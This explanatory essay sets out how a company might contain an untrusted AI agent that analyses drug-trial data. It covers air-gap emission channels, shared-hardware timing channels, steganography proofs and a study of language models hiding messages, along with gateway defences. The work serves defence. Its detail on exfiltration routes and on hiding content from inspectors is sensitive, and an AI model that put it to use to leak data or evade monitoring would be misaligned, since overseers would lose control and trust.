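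Evidence of real-world use is scarce. Guri points out that all the air-gap malware in ESET's review moved its data by USB. *AiR-ViBeR* (2020) mentions, without endorsing it, a 2013 claim by security researchers that they had found malware, nicknamed badBIOS, that passed ultrasound between laptops. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe COTTONMOUTH, a USB connector that attackers used to communicate with air-gapped networks. It contained a hidden radio, so it shows that spies will plant hardware near a valuable target, but not that they have used a computer's own emissions.

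The US National Security Agency and NATO have set limits on emissions for decades under the name TEMPEST. Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a screen from its radio emissions. This kind of eavesdropping works even if no software on the machine is deliberately sending signals, so an outsider could use it on the drug company whether or not the agent was trustworthy.

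### Signals going in

A receiver inside the room would let an outsider send the agent instructions, such as which fact to look for. It could also let information survive a wipe, because someone outside could record what Monday's run sent and send it back to Wednesday's run. The information would not need to be stored on the machine.

A device may still pick up radio signals after its radio is removed. In work dated December 2025, Staat and colleagues tested 14 embedded devices (small computers built for a particular job), including cryptocurrency hardware wallets and a hobby drone. None had a radio in use, but all responded measurably to radio waves. Tracks on the circuit boards acted as antennas, and converters meant for measuring voltages registered the signal.

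The researchers then used one of the boards to receive data at 1,000 bits per second. It made no errors at 3 metres, but at 20 metres it got 781 of 12,565 bits (6.2%) wrong. It received messages through a concrete wall from 5 metres away. The transmitter was powerful, at about 20 watts, and a weaker one would have to be closer.

The finding doesn't yet extend to the drug company's machine, because Staat and colleagues tested no PCs or servers. They believe the effect might occur in laptops and phones, but are unsure whether the operating system would expose good enough data. The attacker also needs code running on the device with access to its converters, and ideally an identical device to practise on. An agent in an ordinary shell might not have access to the converters.

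Earlier inbound methods needed a sensor. Staat and colleagues list a laser aimed at an indicator light (18,200 bits per second from 25 metres) and infrared light shone at a security camera (100 bits per second from 130 metres). BitWhisper also works in both directions. Yisroel Mirsky, one of its inventors, told Scientific American that a simple command needs only about five bits. Five bits are enough to choose among 32 prearranged commands and take less than 40 minutes to send at 8 bits per hour.

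### Defences and their costs

Distance is the simplest protection. Military and government standards divide buildings into zones and keep equipment that handles secrets apart from everything else, which is called red-black separation. Guri recommends keeping radio receivers at least several metres from an air-gapped machine, which mainly takes up floor space. That would prevent the heat leaks and most of the sound and radio leaks, but not the one picked up by a LoRa receiver 87.5 metres away. Sun and colleagues point out that current standards for air-gapped networks do not yet require operators to clear commercial wireless devices from the surrounding 100 metres or so. A company in an office block could not clear that area, because some of the devices may belong to its neighbours.

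Shielding can block radio leaks regardless of what equipment is nearby. A Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting metal that blocks radio waves, can surround one computer or a whole room. In Guri's RAMBO tests, copper foil blocked the signal. He says the foil reduces electric fields by more than 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of more than ten billion. He also considers cages too costly for wide use. Guri and colleagues, describing earlier work called ODINI, report that low-frequency magnetic fields from the processor can still pass through metal shields.

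A metal enclosure also stopped reception in the inbound radio experiment. But TEMPEST tests measure what equipment emits, so a TEMPEST certificate does not show that a device cannot receive outside signals. An operator concerned about inbound messages would have to test for reception separately.

The power cable has to pass through any shield, so it needs a filter that also works at low frequencies. Computer power supplies already contain a filter, but PowerHammer's signal got through it. US rules on interference cover only frequencies above those that PowerHammer used, so a computer can comply fully and still leak. The company should also lock its electrical panel and check its cables for clamps.

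Removing equipment costs less. Without speakers, the machine cannot send SmartAttack's ultrasound. Disconnecting the screen during the run removes the source of PIXHELL's sound and the video cable that TEMPEST-LoRa depends on, but staff can then no longer watch the agent work. Leaving phones and watches outside removes several likely receivers. Guri warns that people try to get around such bans and that enforcing them takes continual effort. A list of approved USB devices is not enough to stop SPECTER, because an approved mouse can carry the signal.

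Monitoring is less dependable. Guri tried to detect RAMBO by watching memory activity from within the operating system, but every approach produced many false alarms because hundreds of ordinary processes use memory all the time. An AI agent would make this worse, since its normal work involves long bursts of heavy computing. Ultrasound detectors react to motion sensors and industrial machinery. Choi and colleagues suggest logging repeated changes in USB device states, but they have not tested a detector, and a sender with administrator rights could tamper with the log.

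Jamming hides the signal in noise. The machine can make this noise itself through random memory activity, but that slows the real work, and malware with enough privileges can switch it off. An external radio jammer uses a lot of power and can interfere with legitimate equipment. A cleaner method, based on Lampson's idea of masking, is to hold the machine's total load constant whatever the agent does. The company would then pay to run the machine at full load all night, even when the agent was idle.

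## Timing and storage channels in shared hardware

A signal sent by sound, radio or heat needs a receiver near the machine. If an isolated workload shares hardware with a connected one, the receiver can be another program on that hardware, and information can move much faster.

Suppose the drug company moves the agent from its locked room to a virtual machine on a server that also handles the company's email. The agent is no longer air-gapped, because the server is connected to a network, even though the agent's virtual machine has no network access. The email system does have access, and it shares a processor and memory with the agent. If the agent can slow down the email system's programs, and one of them measures the delays, the trial result can reach the internet.

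Two machines can have a similar problem if they keep their files on one disk array. Many servers also contain a management controller, a small extra computer that lets staff restart the server and read its temperature remotely. If that controller is on the office network, the server isn't air-gapped, and anyone who can read the temperature can tell how hard the agent is working.

A physically separate machine removes most of these channels because no outside program shares its hardware. The only one left on the company's original machine is the time at which results come out.

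### How one workload can sense another

Programs that share hardware can affect each other's speed. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. If one program fills the cache, it pushes out another program's data, and the second program then waits longer for its own data. The second program can detect that the first was active by timing its own work. Ordinary memory protection doesn't stop this, because the second program never reads the first program's data.

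*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes hardware parts with limited capacity, such as caches, from parts with limited bandwidth, such as the connection to main memory. A cache keeps traces of earlier activity, so two programs that take turns on a processor can communicate through it. Programs can detect competition for bandwidth only while both are running.

A shared disk array can leak through timing too. A host computer keeps recently read files in memory, so a file opens faster if someone else has just read it. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) reports tests of this effect across containers (isolated environments that share one operating system) and virtual machines. With Docker, a common container system, fewer than 0.1% of the transmitted bits were wrong.

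Programs can use a storage channel without a clock. For example, an operating system may keep one table of files for all programs. If one program fills the table, another program's request to open a file fails, and the failure conveys a bit. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, calculated that a channel of this kind could carry about 48 bits per second on an IBM PS/2, a personal computer of the time. Programs can also communicate through data that one job leaves in memory, or through software services they share.

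Designers can eliminate storage channels, at least in a small system. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), researchers have proved mathematically that seL4 has none. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core that controls the hardware. Ge and colleagues add that the proof doesn't cover parts of the machine that the kernel doesn't account for.

### Rates for graphics processors, processors and memory

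The fastest recent result is for a channel between two programs running at the same time on one graphics processor (GPU). Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, measured 20 megabits per second on Nvidia's V100 and 44 on the newer H100. At the higher rate, a terabyte of model weights would take about two days to transfer, compared with ten months for the fastest radio method.

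Dividing a GPU into hardware partitions slows the channel but doesn't close it. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) sent 8,500 bits per second between two partitions of an Nvidia GH200, and 15,500 with about 5% errors. The partitions still share the counters that track heavily used memory and the driver software that responds to them. Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue, because the side-channel leakage was coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their method doesn't need a shared NVLink. The coarseness of the side-channel leakage also gives the drug company little protection, because its agent could be sending data deliberately.

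Even separate GPUs in the same server can leak information. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that two GPUs competed for the controller that manages the server's main memory. A cooperating sender and receiver used this competition to exchange 20 to 50 bits per second with an error rate of at most 2%.

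Song and colleagues also used the delays as a side channel against a language model that wasn't cooperating. They could estimate the length of an answer from how long the model spent generating it, with a correlation of 0.99. That figure applies only when the receiver could tell one request from the next, which it couldn't do in three of nine fresh runs. With some models they could also tell whether the model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter than answers. An unmodified production system for serving models, vLLM with LMCache, did not leak in any of four configurations, perhaps because it used main memory only in short bursts.

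*On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) reports a timing channel that carries up to 16 megabits per second between separate cores of one processor. Earlier processor channels that it lists for comparison reached about 0.9 to 1.4 megabits per second. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) reports 2.9 megabits per second through a cache that compresses its contents, compared with 220 kilobits per second for the standard cache method.

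Some timing channels in memory are side effects of a security measure. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can corrupt neighbouring rows, a fault called Rowhammer. Newer memory prevents this by pausing to refresh the threatened rows, which also delays other programs. In *RogueRFM*, Taneja and Qureshi (2025) simulated a four-core computer and used these pauses to send 62.6 kilobytes per second through one memory channel (the link between a processor and its memory). The simulated timing channel worked even when each program had its own section of memory, because a pause stops all the sections at once.

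*When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) describes a similar leak in another Rowhammer protection. It proposes scheduling the refreshes independently of what programs do, so that the delays no longer reveal program activity.

| Source | Shared part | Rate | Errors | Evidence | Time to send 5,000 patient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Talbot | One GPU | 44 Mbit/s | — | Measured | 1 second |
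| *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* | Processor, separate cores | 16 Mbit/s | 4.5% | Measured | 2.5 seconds |
| Taneja and Qureshi | Main memory | 62.6 kB/s | None without other workloads | Simulated | 80 seconds |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | One partitioned GPU | 8,500 bits/s | 1.5% | Measured | 78 minutes |
| Song and colleagues | Memory controller, separate GPUs | 50 bits/s | 0.5% | Measured | 9 days |

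The times are for sending 40 million bits of records, with no allowance for errors, to a receiver that is ready and tuned to the signal. In Song and colleagues' first attempt, the receiver had not yet calibrated itself on known bits and did no better than guessing. An agent that had never tested its receiver could fail in the same way.

### Why noise doesn't close a channel

Other programs on the machine add noise, so the limit that reduced PowerHammer's useful rate applies here too. If noise flips each of two symbols with the same probability p, the channel's capacity is C = 1 − H(p) bits per symbol, with H(p) defined as before. When one symbol in ten is wrong, H(0.1) is about 0.47, so each symbol can carry about 0.53 bits. Capacity reaches zero only at p = 0.5, when the received symbol gives no information about the one sent. If more than half the symbols are wrong, the receiver can reverse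 them.

With p = 0.1, sending each bit three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to 2.8%, and sending it five times reduces the rate to 0.9%. More efficient codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any transmission rate below the channel's capacity, so noise slows a message but doesn't stop it.

The formula gives about 48 usable bits per second for Song and colleagues' channel when it sends 50 bits per second. At 100 bits per second, the error rate rose to about 9%, and the usable rate rose to only 56 bits per second. In Taneja and Qureshi's simulation, running one additional workload reduced accuracy to 85%. If 0s and 1s were equally likely to be misread, about 24 of the 62.6 kilobytes per second would remain usable.

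Operators can add noise to a channel, but this slows the system for other users. Gligor reports that running extra programs that randomly disturb the shared component cuts a typical channel's rate by up to about 75%. Another method, called fuzzy time, gives programs only a randomised clock. It slowed a VAX computer by 5% to 6%.

### Thresholds in the Orange Book

The US Department of Defense set limits for covert channels in its 1985 standard for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The relevant part, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, accepts that removing every slow channel could cost too much performance. It gives three figures:

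- Above 100 bits per second, a channel is "high", and a system that contains one should not be called secure. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 0.1 bits per second, administrators should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

Based on these figures, Gligor's guide recommends that developers eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, and slow any they can't eliminate to 1 bit per second or less. Developers should also provide auditing for channels that stay above 0.1 bits per second, but can ignore slower ones.

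The standard required only that administrators be able to audit storage channels, so they could leave auditing off. Even with auditing on, an audit may fail to distinguish a leak from ordinary activity, and it can't generally recover what leaked, because the sender can encrypt the message first.

Gligor also doubted that fixed thresholds made sense. In one of his examples, a system processes 10,000 satellite images and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold. An hour of leakage would still expose less than 0.2% of the images, which he considered negligible.

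Four of the five rates in the table exceed 100 bits per second, the fastest by a factor of 440,000. Current US guidance still includes covert-channel analysis but doesn't make it routine. CSF Tools' *SC-31* describes a control in the government's security catalogue under which organisations look for covert channels and estimate their maximum rates. The catalogue's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all leave it out.

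### Short messages

A slow channel can still leak a short secret. Gligor considered a 64-bit encryption key that stays in use for eight hours. At 0.1 bits per second, a rate the Orange Book allows, the key would leak in under 11 minutes. He suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, showed that a system can be unsafe even if its covert channel has zero capacity. In their example, the first bit takes one unit of time to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before, so sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as the message gets longer, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet the channel can still send four bits without error in 15 units.

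Capacity describes the long-run rate, but a short message may be complete before the long run matters. Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion", which states how many bits a system may leak, in how much time and with what accuracy. The drug company would have to set its limit below one reliable bit in 24 hours, since one bit reveals whether the drug worked. No threshold in the Orange Book is nearly that strict. At 0.1 bits per second, a 24-hour run could leak 8,640 bits.

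### When a result appears

An agent with its own machine can still leak information through the timing of its exports, because a receiver only needs to see the drive leave the room. Suppose a technician brings out the report as soon as the agent finishes, and someone in the corridor notes the time to the minute. The agent can choose to finish in any of the 1,440 minutes of its 24-hour run, so the time can carry up to log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits. If the observer notes only the hour, it can carry up to about 4.6 bits.

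The agent could leak information through timing without intending to. An analysis might finish early because the drug had an obvious effect, and the early finish could reveal that result. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' tests, a language model's refusals could be recognized because they were short.

Whether a job finishes can also be a signal. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database that makes a change only if every user approves it. One user can secretly signal to another by approving or refusing. Random refusals would hide the signal, but they would also obstruct legitimate work. With 15 users, a change needs about five attempts on average if each user refuses 10% of the time, and about 211 if each refuses 30% of the time.

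A fixed release schedule avoids this trade-off. The technician takes out a drive at six every Tuesday evening, even if the agent finished at noon or failed. A failure notice goes on the drive, where only authorised readers can see it. The machine has to stay equally busy until six, or quieter fans could reveal when the work ended. The company must also set the length of the run in advance, because an extension would show that the agent was late. The schedule delays a result that is ready at noon by six hours, and it doesn't prevent leaks through the report itself.

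Timing can also leak information during loading. When an ordinary computer sends data to a secret one, it usually waits for confirmation that the data arrived, and the secret computer can signal by delaying its reply. Moskowitz and Kang's "pump" sits between the two computers, stores the data and sends the confirmation itself, after a random delay based on the secret computer's average response time. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) describes newer mechanisms, built by seL4's developers, for one-way messages designed to allow no timing signal in the other direction. The drug company doesn't need either approach while a technician loads the records by hand.

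### Separation, partitioning and time protection

The simplest defence is to give the agent hardware that nobody else uses. The company then pays for a whole machine even when the agent needs only part of it.

If the agent has to share a server, the operator can divide up the parts that cause the leak. Song and colleagues found that a busy GPU delayed another GPU's memory reads by 336 nanoseconds when both used the same memory controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones. Using separate controllers requires a server with more than one, and they did not measure the effect on performance. They also tried keeping the amount of memory in use constant. With 256 megabytes of padding, the accuracy of a receiver that had adapted to the defence fell from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing.

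Partitioning prevents a leak only if it separates the component that leaks. Nvidia's GPU partitions still shared the counters, and separate sections of memory did not prevent the simulated Rowhammer leak.

Ge and colleagues built a more general approach, called time protection, into the seL4 kernel. It is meant to stop one program from affecting another's speed, much as memory protection stops one program from reading another's data. The kernel gives each program its own share of the large caches and its own copy of most of the kernel. When programs take turns on a core, the kernel clears the small caches and other temporary records between turns. Clearing takes longer when there is more changed data to save, which would itself be a signal, so the kernel always waits as long as the slowest clearing could take. It also stops one program's hardware alerts from interrupting another.

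In one test, programs communicated at 395 bits per second through a shared kernel. Time protection reduced the estimated leak from 0.79 bits per signal to 0.0006, which Ge and colleagues called closed or negligible. If the remaining leak is real, it carries about 0.3 bits per second, enough to reveal the trial result within seconds. A larger leak remained in one cache on the Intel-type processor, and it shrank when the researchers turned off a feature that loads data in advance.

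The effect on speed was modest. With half the cache and the fixed waits, test programs on the Intel-type processor ran 0.1% to 5.5% slower. On an Arm processor, one test program ran 0.3% slower, and another ran 2% faster because a neighbouring program could no longer push its data out of the cache.

Purpose-built hardware can reduce the slowdown from clearing. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) added one instruction to an open-source processor core running seL4. Clearing the core at every switch closed the channels they tested and slowed programs by 1.0% on average. They used a prototype on a reprogrammable chip running at 50 megahertz, far slower than a commercial processor.

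Neither experiment covered programs that compete for main memory while running at the same time, as the programs in Song and colleagues' tests did. Ge and colleagues assumed that a system confining an untrusted program would run only one program, or one group of programs allowed to communicate, at a time. On a server with many cores, that could leave most of them idle, in which case a separate small machine may be cheaper.

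seL4 also still lacks a complete proof that time protection works. The effort to produce one relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software, as Sison (2026) explains. Such a contract has to specify which parts of the processor can affect timing and how the kernel can control them. If a processor has a part that breaks the contract, the proof won't rule out a leak through it.

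## Information hidden in the exported research

Giving the agent its own machine and releasing its research on a fixed schedule closes most of the channels that depend on shared hardware and timing. The drive that carries the research still leaves the room every cycle, and it usually has more capacity than any other path out. Nobody tries to block it, because the company wants the information on it. RAMBO's radio signal, at 1,000 bits per second, would need about 22 hours to send a ten-megabyte dataset, which the drive carries out in one trip without errors. The report's readers can receive any information hidden in it, and if the company later publishes the report, anyone can.

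### The log₂ N limit

If an export can take N different forms, it carries at most log₂ N bits, counting the intended result and anything hidden together. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves this for any program that turns a secret input into a visible output. With X as the secret, O as the output, and H as entropy (the average uncertainty, in bits), the argument fits on one line:

leak = H(O) − H(O | X) ≤ H(O) ≤ log₂ N

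The leak is the uncertainty about the output, H(O), minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the secret. The remaining uncertainty can't be negative, so the leak is at most H(O). This entropy is highest when all N possible outputs are equally likely, in which case it equals log₂ N. In an example from *NIFuzz* (2025), a program with four possible outputs can leak at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

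Suppose the drug company replaces the written report with a form that has four grades for benefit and four for side effects. That makes 16 possible verdicts, or 4 bits. At one verdict a day, the form carries at most 1,460 bits a year, which is about 182 characters of text.

The limit holds however clever the agent is, and encryption doesn't raise it. Alvim (2014) notes that a channel with a small capacity leaks little, whatever the outsider knew beforehand. An export with N possible forms can multiply an outsider's average chance of guessing a secret on the first try by at most N. With 16 possible verdicts, the chance of guessing a 256-bit encryption key rises from 1 in 2²⁵⁶ to at most 1 in 2²⁵², which is still negligible, but the chance of guessing whether the drug worked can rise from one half to certainty.

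A patient sender can spread a longer secret over many exports. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the minimum number n. If the secret has q equally likely values, each export carries C bits, and the receiver accepts a probability δ of getting the secret wrong, then

n ≥ (log₂ q − h(δ) − δ log₂(q − 1)) / C

where h is the function that the earlier noise formulas called H(p). The 256-bit key needs at least 64 daily verdicts, and accepting a 1% chance of error doesn't save even one of them. The 40 million bits of patient records would take ten million verdicts, or about 27,000 years.

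N has to account for every difference an outsider can observe, such as the file's name, its size, and whether an export appeared at all. If someone notes the minute at which each verdict comes out, there are 16 × 1,440 = 23,040 possibilities, and the limit rises from 4 bits to about 14.5.

Ordinary files have far higher limits. Each of the 8 million bits in a one-megabyte file can be 0 or 1, so N is 2^(8,000,000) and the limit is 8 million bits. Five such files could hold the full records of all 5,000 patients.

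### Why the hidden share is smaller

An export that used all 8 million bits for a secret would look like random noise, and the colleague at the release point would stop it. A report has to be readable, answer the company's question and agree with the records, and each requirement rules out nearly all possible files. If M acceptable files remain for a given set of records, the agent can hide at most log₂ M bits by choosing among them.

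On the 16-verdict form, M may be 1. The agent can then hide information only by giving a wrong verdict, which somebody may later discover. If two verdicts are equally defensible, it can hide one bit by choosing between them.

Entropy measures how much choice there is at each step of writing a long report, even though nobody can count all the acceptable versions. Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content, called the covertext. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that, for a broad class of sources, the number of hidden bits per unit of covertext can approach the source's entropy, which is the maximum possible.

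That entropy varies widely. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds of covertext in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*. A choice among 40 equally likely symbols offers 5.32 bits per step. Speech from an audio model averaged 0.35 bits, because each step is largely predictable from the previous ones. They report that 30 seconds of this speech could hide 225 kilobytes. But at 24,000 steps per second, 0.35 bits per step comes to about 252,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes, so they probably meant kilobits.

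Suppose the drug company's agent has an average of one bit of free choice per word. A 5,000-word report could then hide up to 5,000 bits, about 2% of the limit for a text file of that length. That is far too little for the patient records but enough for 19 copies of the encryption key.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, described two accomplices locked in separate cells who can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery, but he insists on being able to read everything. The prisoners accept, provided they can check that each message is genuine. They then have to plan their escape in messages that seem innocent to the warden.

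Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traces the problem to systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host of the communication channel would decrypt each message and confirm that it contained only the agreed data. Simmons showed that a message could pass this check and still carry a secret. If two different encrypted messages both decrypt to the same correct text, the sender's choice between them conveys one bit. The host concludes that the text hides nothing, which Simmons grants "technically speaking, is true", because the secret is in which encrypted message the sender chose.

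In Simmons's first version, hidden bits used up some of the bits that protected the message against forgery, so each hidden bit doubled a forger's chance of success. He then found two digital signature schemes with enough spare capacity for a sender to hide a message as long as the open one without weakening that protection. Another cryptographer broke one of the schemes within a week of the conference where Simmons presented the work, but the other was enough to show that this was possible.

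The drug company is in the warden's position, and the agent and some outside reader are the prisoners. The company is worse off than the host in Simmons's treaty system, because the host knew in advance what each message should contain and the company can't work out the report for itself.

### Cachin's definition of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's job into a statistical test. Let P_C be the probability distribution of messages from a sender with nothing to hide, and P_S the distribution of messages from one who is hiding something. The warden sees a message and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin calls a system ε-secure if

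D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)] ≤ ε

where the sum runs over all possible messages x. D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical. The system is then perfectly secure, and the warden might as well guess without looking at the message.

When ε is above zero, a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). Suppose one in ten of a leaking agent's reports contains a phrase that an honest agent would never write, and the other nine can't be told apart from honest ones. Then P_S is 0.9 times P_C for every honest report, so D = log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The company will miss the leak in any one report with probability 2^(−0.15), or 90%.

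However, small differences add up over many reports. If the company receives 180 such reports in a year and they are independent, the chance of missing the phrase in all of them is 0.9¹⁸⁰, about six in a billion. D must be exactly zero for the company to learn nothing no matter how many reports it collects.

Cachin warned that all this depends on how well the model fits real messages. One-time pad encryption produces what looks like random bits, so it is perfectly secure under the definition if innocent messages are random bits too. But he wrote that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption", and the company would not release a report made of random bits either.

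### What the existence results prove

Later work showed that perfect security doesn't require such strange messages. Wang and Moulin proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that a sender can hide messages at a rate above zero while keeping the distribution exactly unchanged. They assumed that the covertext consists of independent symbols drawn from one distribution, which describes language poorly. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* extended the result to sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. It also showed that some assumption about the source is unavoidable.

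Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the restriction on the covertext's structure. They proved an exact condition for perfect security and showed that a sender can meet it for any covertext whose distribution is known, including the output of a language model. In tests with text, speech and image models, they measured no difference between ordinary output and output carrying a hidden message beyond the computer's rounding error. Two of the earlier methods they tested consistently produced differences many orders of magnitude larger.

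The proof rests on several conditions:

- The sender and receiver know the exact distribution of innocent messages.
- They share a secret key that they exchanged beforehand over a secure channel.
- The warden only watches, and each message arrives unaltered.

An agent acting alone may fail the second condition. Two copies of the same model might settle on the same key without communicating, but the company also has a copy and could in principle work out the key. A company that rewrites reports before releasing them breaks the third condition. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) also says the method makes some errors and needs too much computation to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary. The errors are the smaller obstacle, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues kept them below one per million bits.

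*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash could hide short messages in ordinary-looking answers when told to, though their success varied widely. These are among their developers' smaller models, and they were following instructions, so the finding doesn't show how often a stronger agent would hide something without being told to.

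### Why inspection cannot certify a report

The existence results show that, in the worst case, a clean inspection provides no evidence that a report is free of hidden information. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that Tuesday's report hides something. If honest and leaking agents produce reports with the same distribution, any test of the report's contents, however long or sophisticated, gives a clean result equally often for both, so a clean result leaves the chance at 1%. Christian Schroeder de Witt told Quanta Magazine that when the relative entropy between the two distributions is zero, "you cannot rely on statistical analysis".

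Real attempts to hide information will often be clumsier, and inspection can catch some of them. But the company lacks a clear baseline for comparison, because nobody knows the distribution of reports that an honest agent would write about this trial. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), Baek, Africa and colleagues raise a similar objection about language models' written reasoning. Classical definitions of steganography require a known reference distribution, and there is no feasible way to know one for such reasoning. They add that hidden content can look entirely normal, while odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. The company could therefore approve a report that leaks information or reject a harmless one.

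Their alternative is to measure what a text enables people to do. If readers who can decode the text make better decisions with it than readers who can't, the difference, which they call the steganographic gap, indicates hidden content. This removes the need for a reference distribution, but it requires someone who can decode the message or at least stand in for a reader who can. The company may have no such person at its release point. But it controls how many forms an export can take, and the log₂ N limit holds even for a perfectly hidden message.

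### Exports compared by the choice they leave

Exports differ in size and in how much of their content the task determines. The sizes below are examples. Each upper limit is based on size alone, so the actual amount of hidden information will be smaller.

| Export | Example size | Upper limit | What the task settles | What the agent can choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 digits | 10 bits | The value, if the company has set the method | Method and rounding, if it hasn't |
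| Computer-checked proof | 100 kB | 800,000 bits | The theorem and the validity of each step | The route, intermediate results and names |
| Prose report | 30 kB | 240,000 bits | The main findings | Wording, order and emphasis |
| Analysis code | 50 kB | 400,000 bits | The output on test cases | Structure, names, comments and behaviour on untested inputs |
| Cleaned dataset | 10 MB | 80 million bits | Values copied from the records | Corrections, exclusions and order |
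| Model weights | 100 MB | 800 million bits | Performance on test data | Nearly every individual value |

A single number leaves the agent the least room to hide information, provided the company fixes the method and the precision before the run. Allowing 15 digits instead of three raises the limit on hidden information from about 10 bits to 50, and nobody reading a drug trial needs the extra 12 digits. Even a number with no hidden content can be damaging, because a share trader wants to know what proportion of patients improved.

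A report can hide more information than its length suggests, because the agent can word the same finding in many ways and a reader has no reason to prefer one. Code is more constrained, since staff can run it and compare the results, but two programs can give the same results on every test and still differ in thousands of small ways. Unlike a report, code can also run on a computer outside the room, and its behaviour there may matter more than any message in its text.

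How much the agent can hide in a dataset depends largely on whether the company can compare it with the original. Staff can check copied values against the records line by line. They can't easily check the agent's judgement about which entries were errors, and if the agent generated artificial patients to protect the real ones' privacy, there is no original to compare with. The agent can also hide information in the order of the rows. If any order of the 5,000 rows is acceptable, there are 5,000! possible orders, enough to encode about 54,000 bits. Sorting the rows by a fixed rule removes that choice with almost no effort.

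Hidden information is hardest to limit in model weights. If the company asks the agent to train a small model that predicts side effects, the company can measure how well the model predicts but can't say what any individual weight should be. Training twice on the same data from different random starting points normally produces two different sets of weights that perform about equally well. People also can't review weights by reading them, as they would a report. Weights and datasets can also pass traits on to other models, which is a separate problem from hidden messages.

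### Correctness and confidentiality

Suppose the company asks for a proof that its dosing software can never exceed the maximum dose, and a proof checker, a program that tests every step against the rules of logic, accepts the result. The company can then rely on the theorem as far as the checker and the formal statement are sound, even if it doesn't trust the agent, but the check doesn't show whether the proof also contains hidden information.

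The checker does not rule out leaks. If the agent could submit any of 1,024 valid proofs of a theorem, its choice can carry 10 bits of hidden information, and the checker would accept every one of those proofs. A long proof has far more valid versions. Simmons's host had the same problem when he decrypted a message and found exactly the text he expected, but could not see that the sender had chosen between two ways of encrypting it.

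Verification still helps with confidentiality because it rules out every false export that the agent might have used to carry a message. How much it helps depends on how many correct exports remain. A number computed by a fixed method has only one correct value, so an agent can hide a message in it only by giving a wrong value and risking detection. In a proof, program or report, the agent can keep every line correct and still make thousands of choices that could carry a message.

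## Checking and limiting what is released

Inspection can't prove that a report contains no hidden information, so the company has to rely on controlling which files leave, in what form and in what quantity.

### The drive at the release point

Governments move files off secret networks through cross-domain gateways, which are sets of controls between two networks with different levels of trust. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes what such a gateway does. Adapted to the drug company's drive, the procedure would look like this:

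1. The technician hands over the drive with a list of the files that should be on it. The gateway blocks everything by default, so an unlisted file goes no further.
2. Software compares each file with a schema, a description of what that kind of file may contain. A dataset with an unexpected column fails.
3. Software rebuilds each file in a standard format, keeping the content that readers need and dropping hidden fields and other leftovers.
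4. Someone who knows the trial reads the rebuilt files and approves or rejects them.
5. The gateway compares the number and size of the files with set limits, and blocks the export if it exceeds them.
6. The gateway logs the files, the decisions and any change to its own settings.
7. The technician copies the approved files onto a new drive, and the original stays behind.

Newer rules from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cover manual exports. Files that fail a check should go into quarantine until someone reviews them, and staff should search text from secret systems for keywords. A keyword search can catch a careless mistake, but the Directorate warned in earlier guidance that the search alone won't stop a deliberate leak.

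Rebuilding the files removes any message stored in their metadata or spacing, but not one hidden in the choice of words. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that people are unreliable at spotting hidden content without technical help, and can do worse when the material is longer or arrives more often. It concludes that a gateway handling complex files "can only reduce the bandwidth" of covert channels.

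### How research data centres check results

British research data centres have run a similar arrangement for years, with human researchers instead of an AI agent. Approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as hospital data, inside a closed computing environment. DARE UK, a national programme for research on sensitive data, explains in *GRAIMATTER* that staff must check every file before anyone may take it out.

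The centres follow a framework called the Five Safes, which Oldfield and Green (2024), in *SACRO*, set out as safe people, projects, setting, data and outputs. Each one corresponds to a question:

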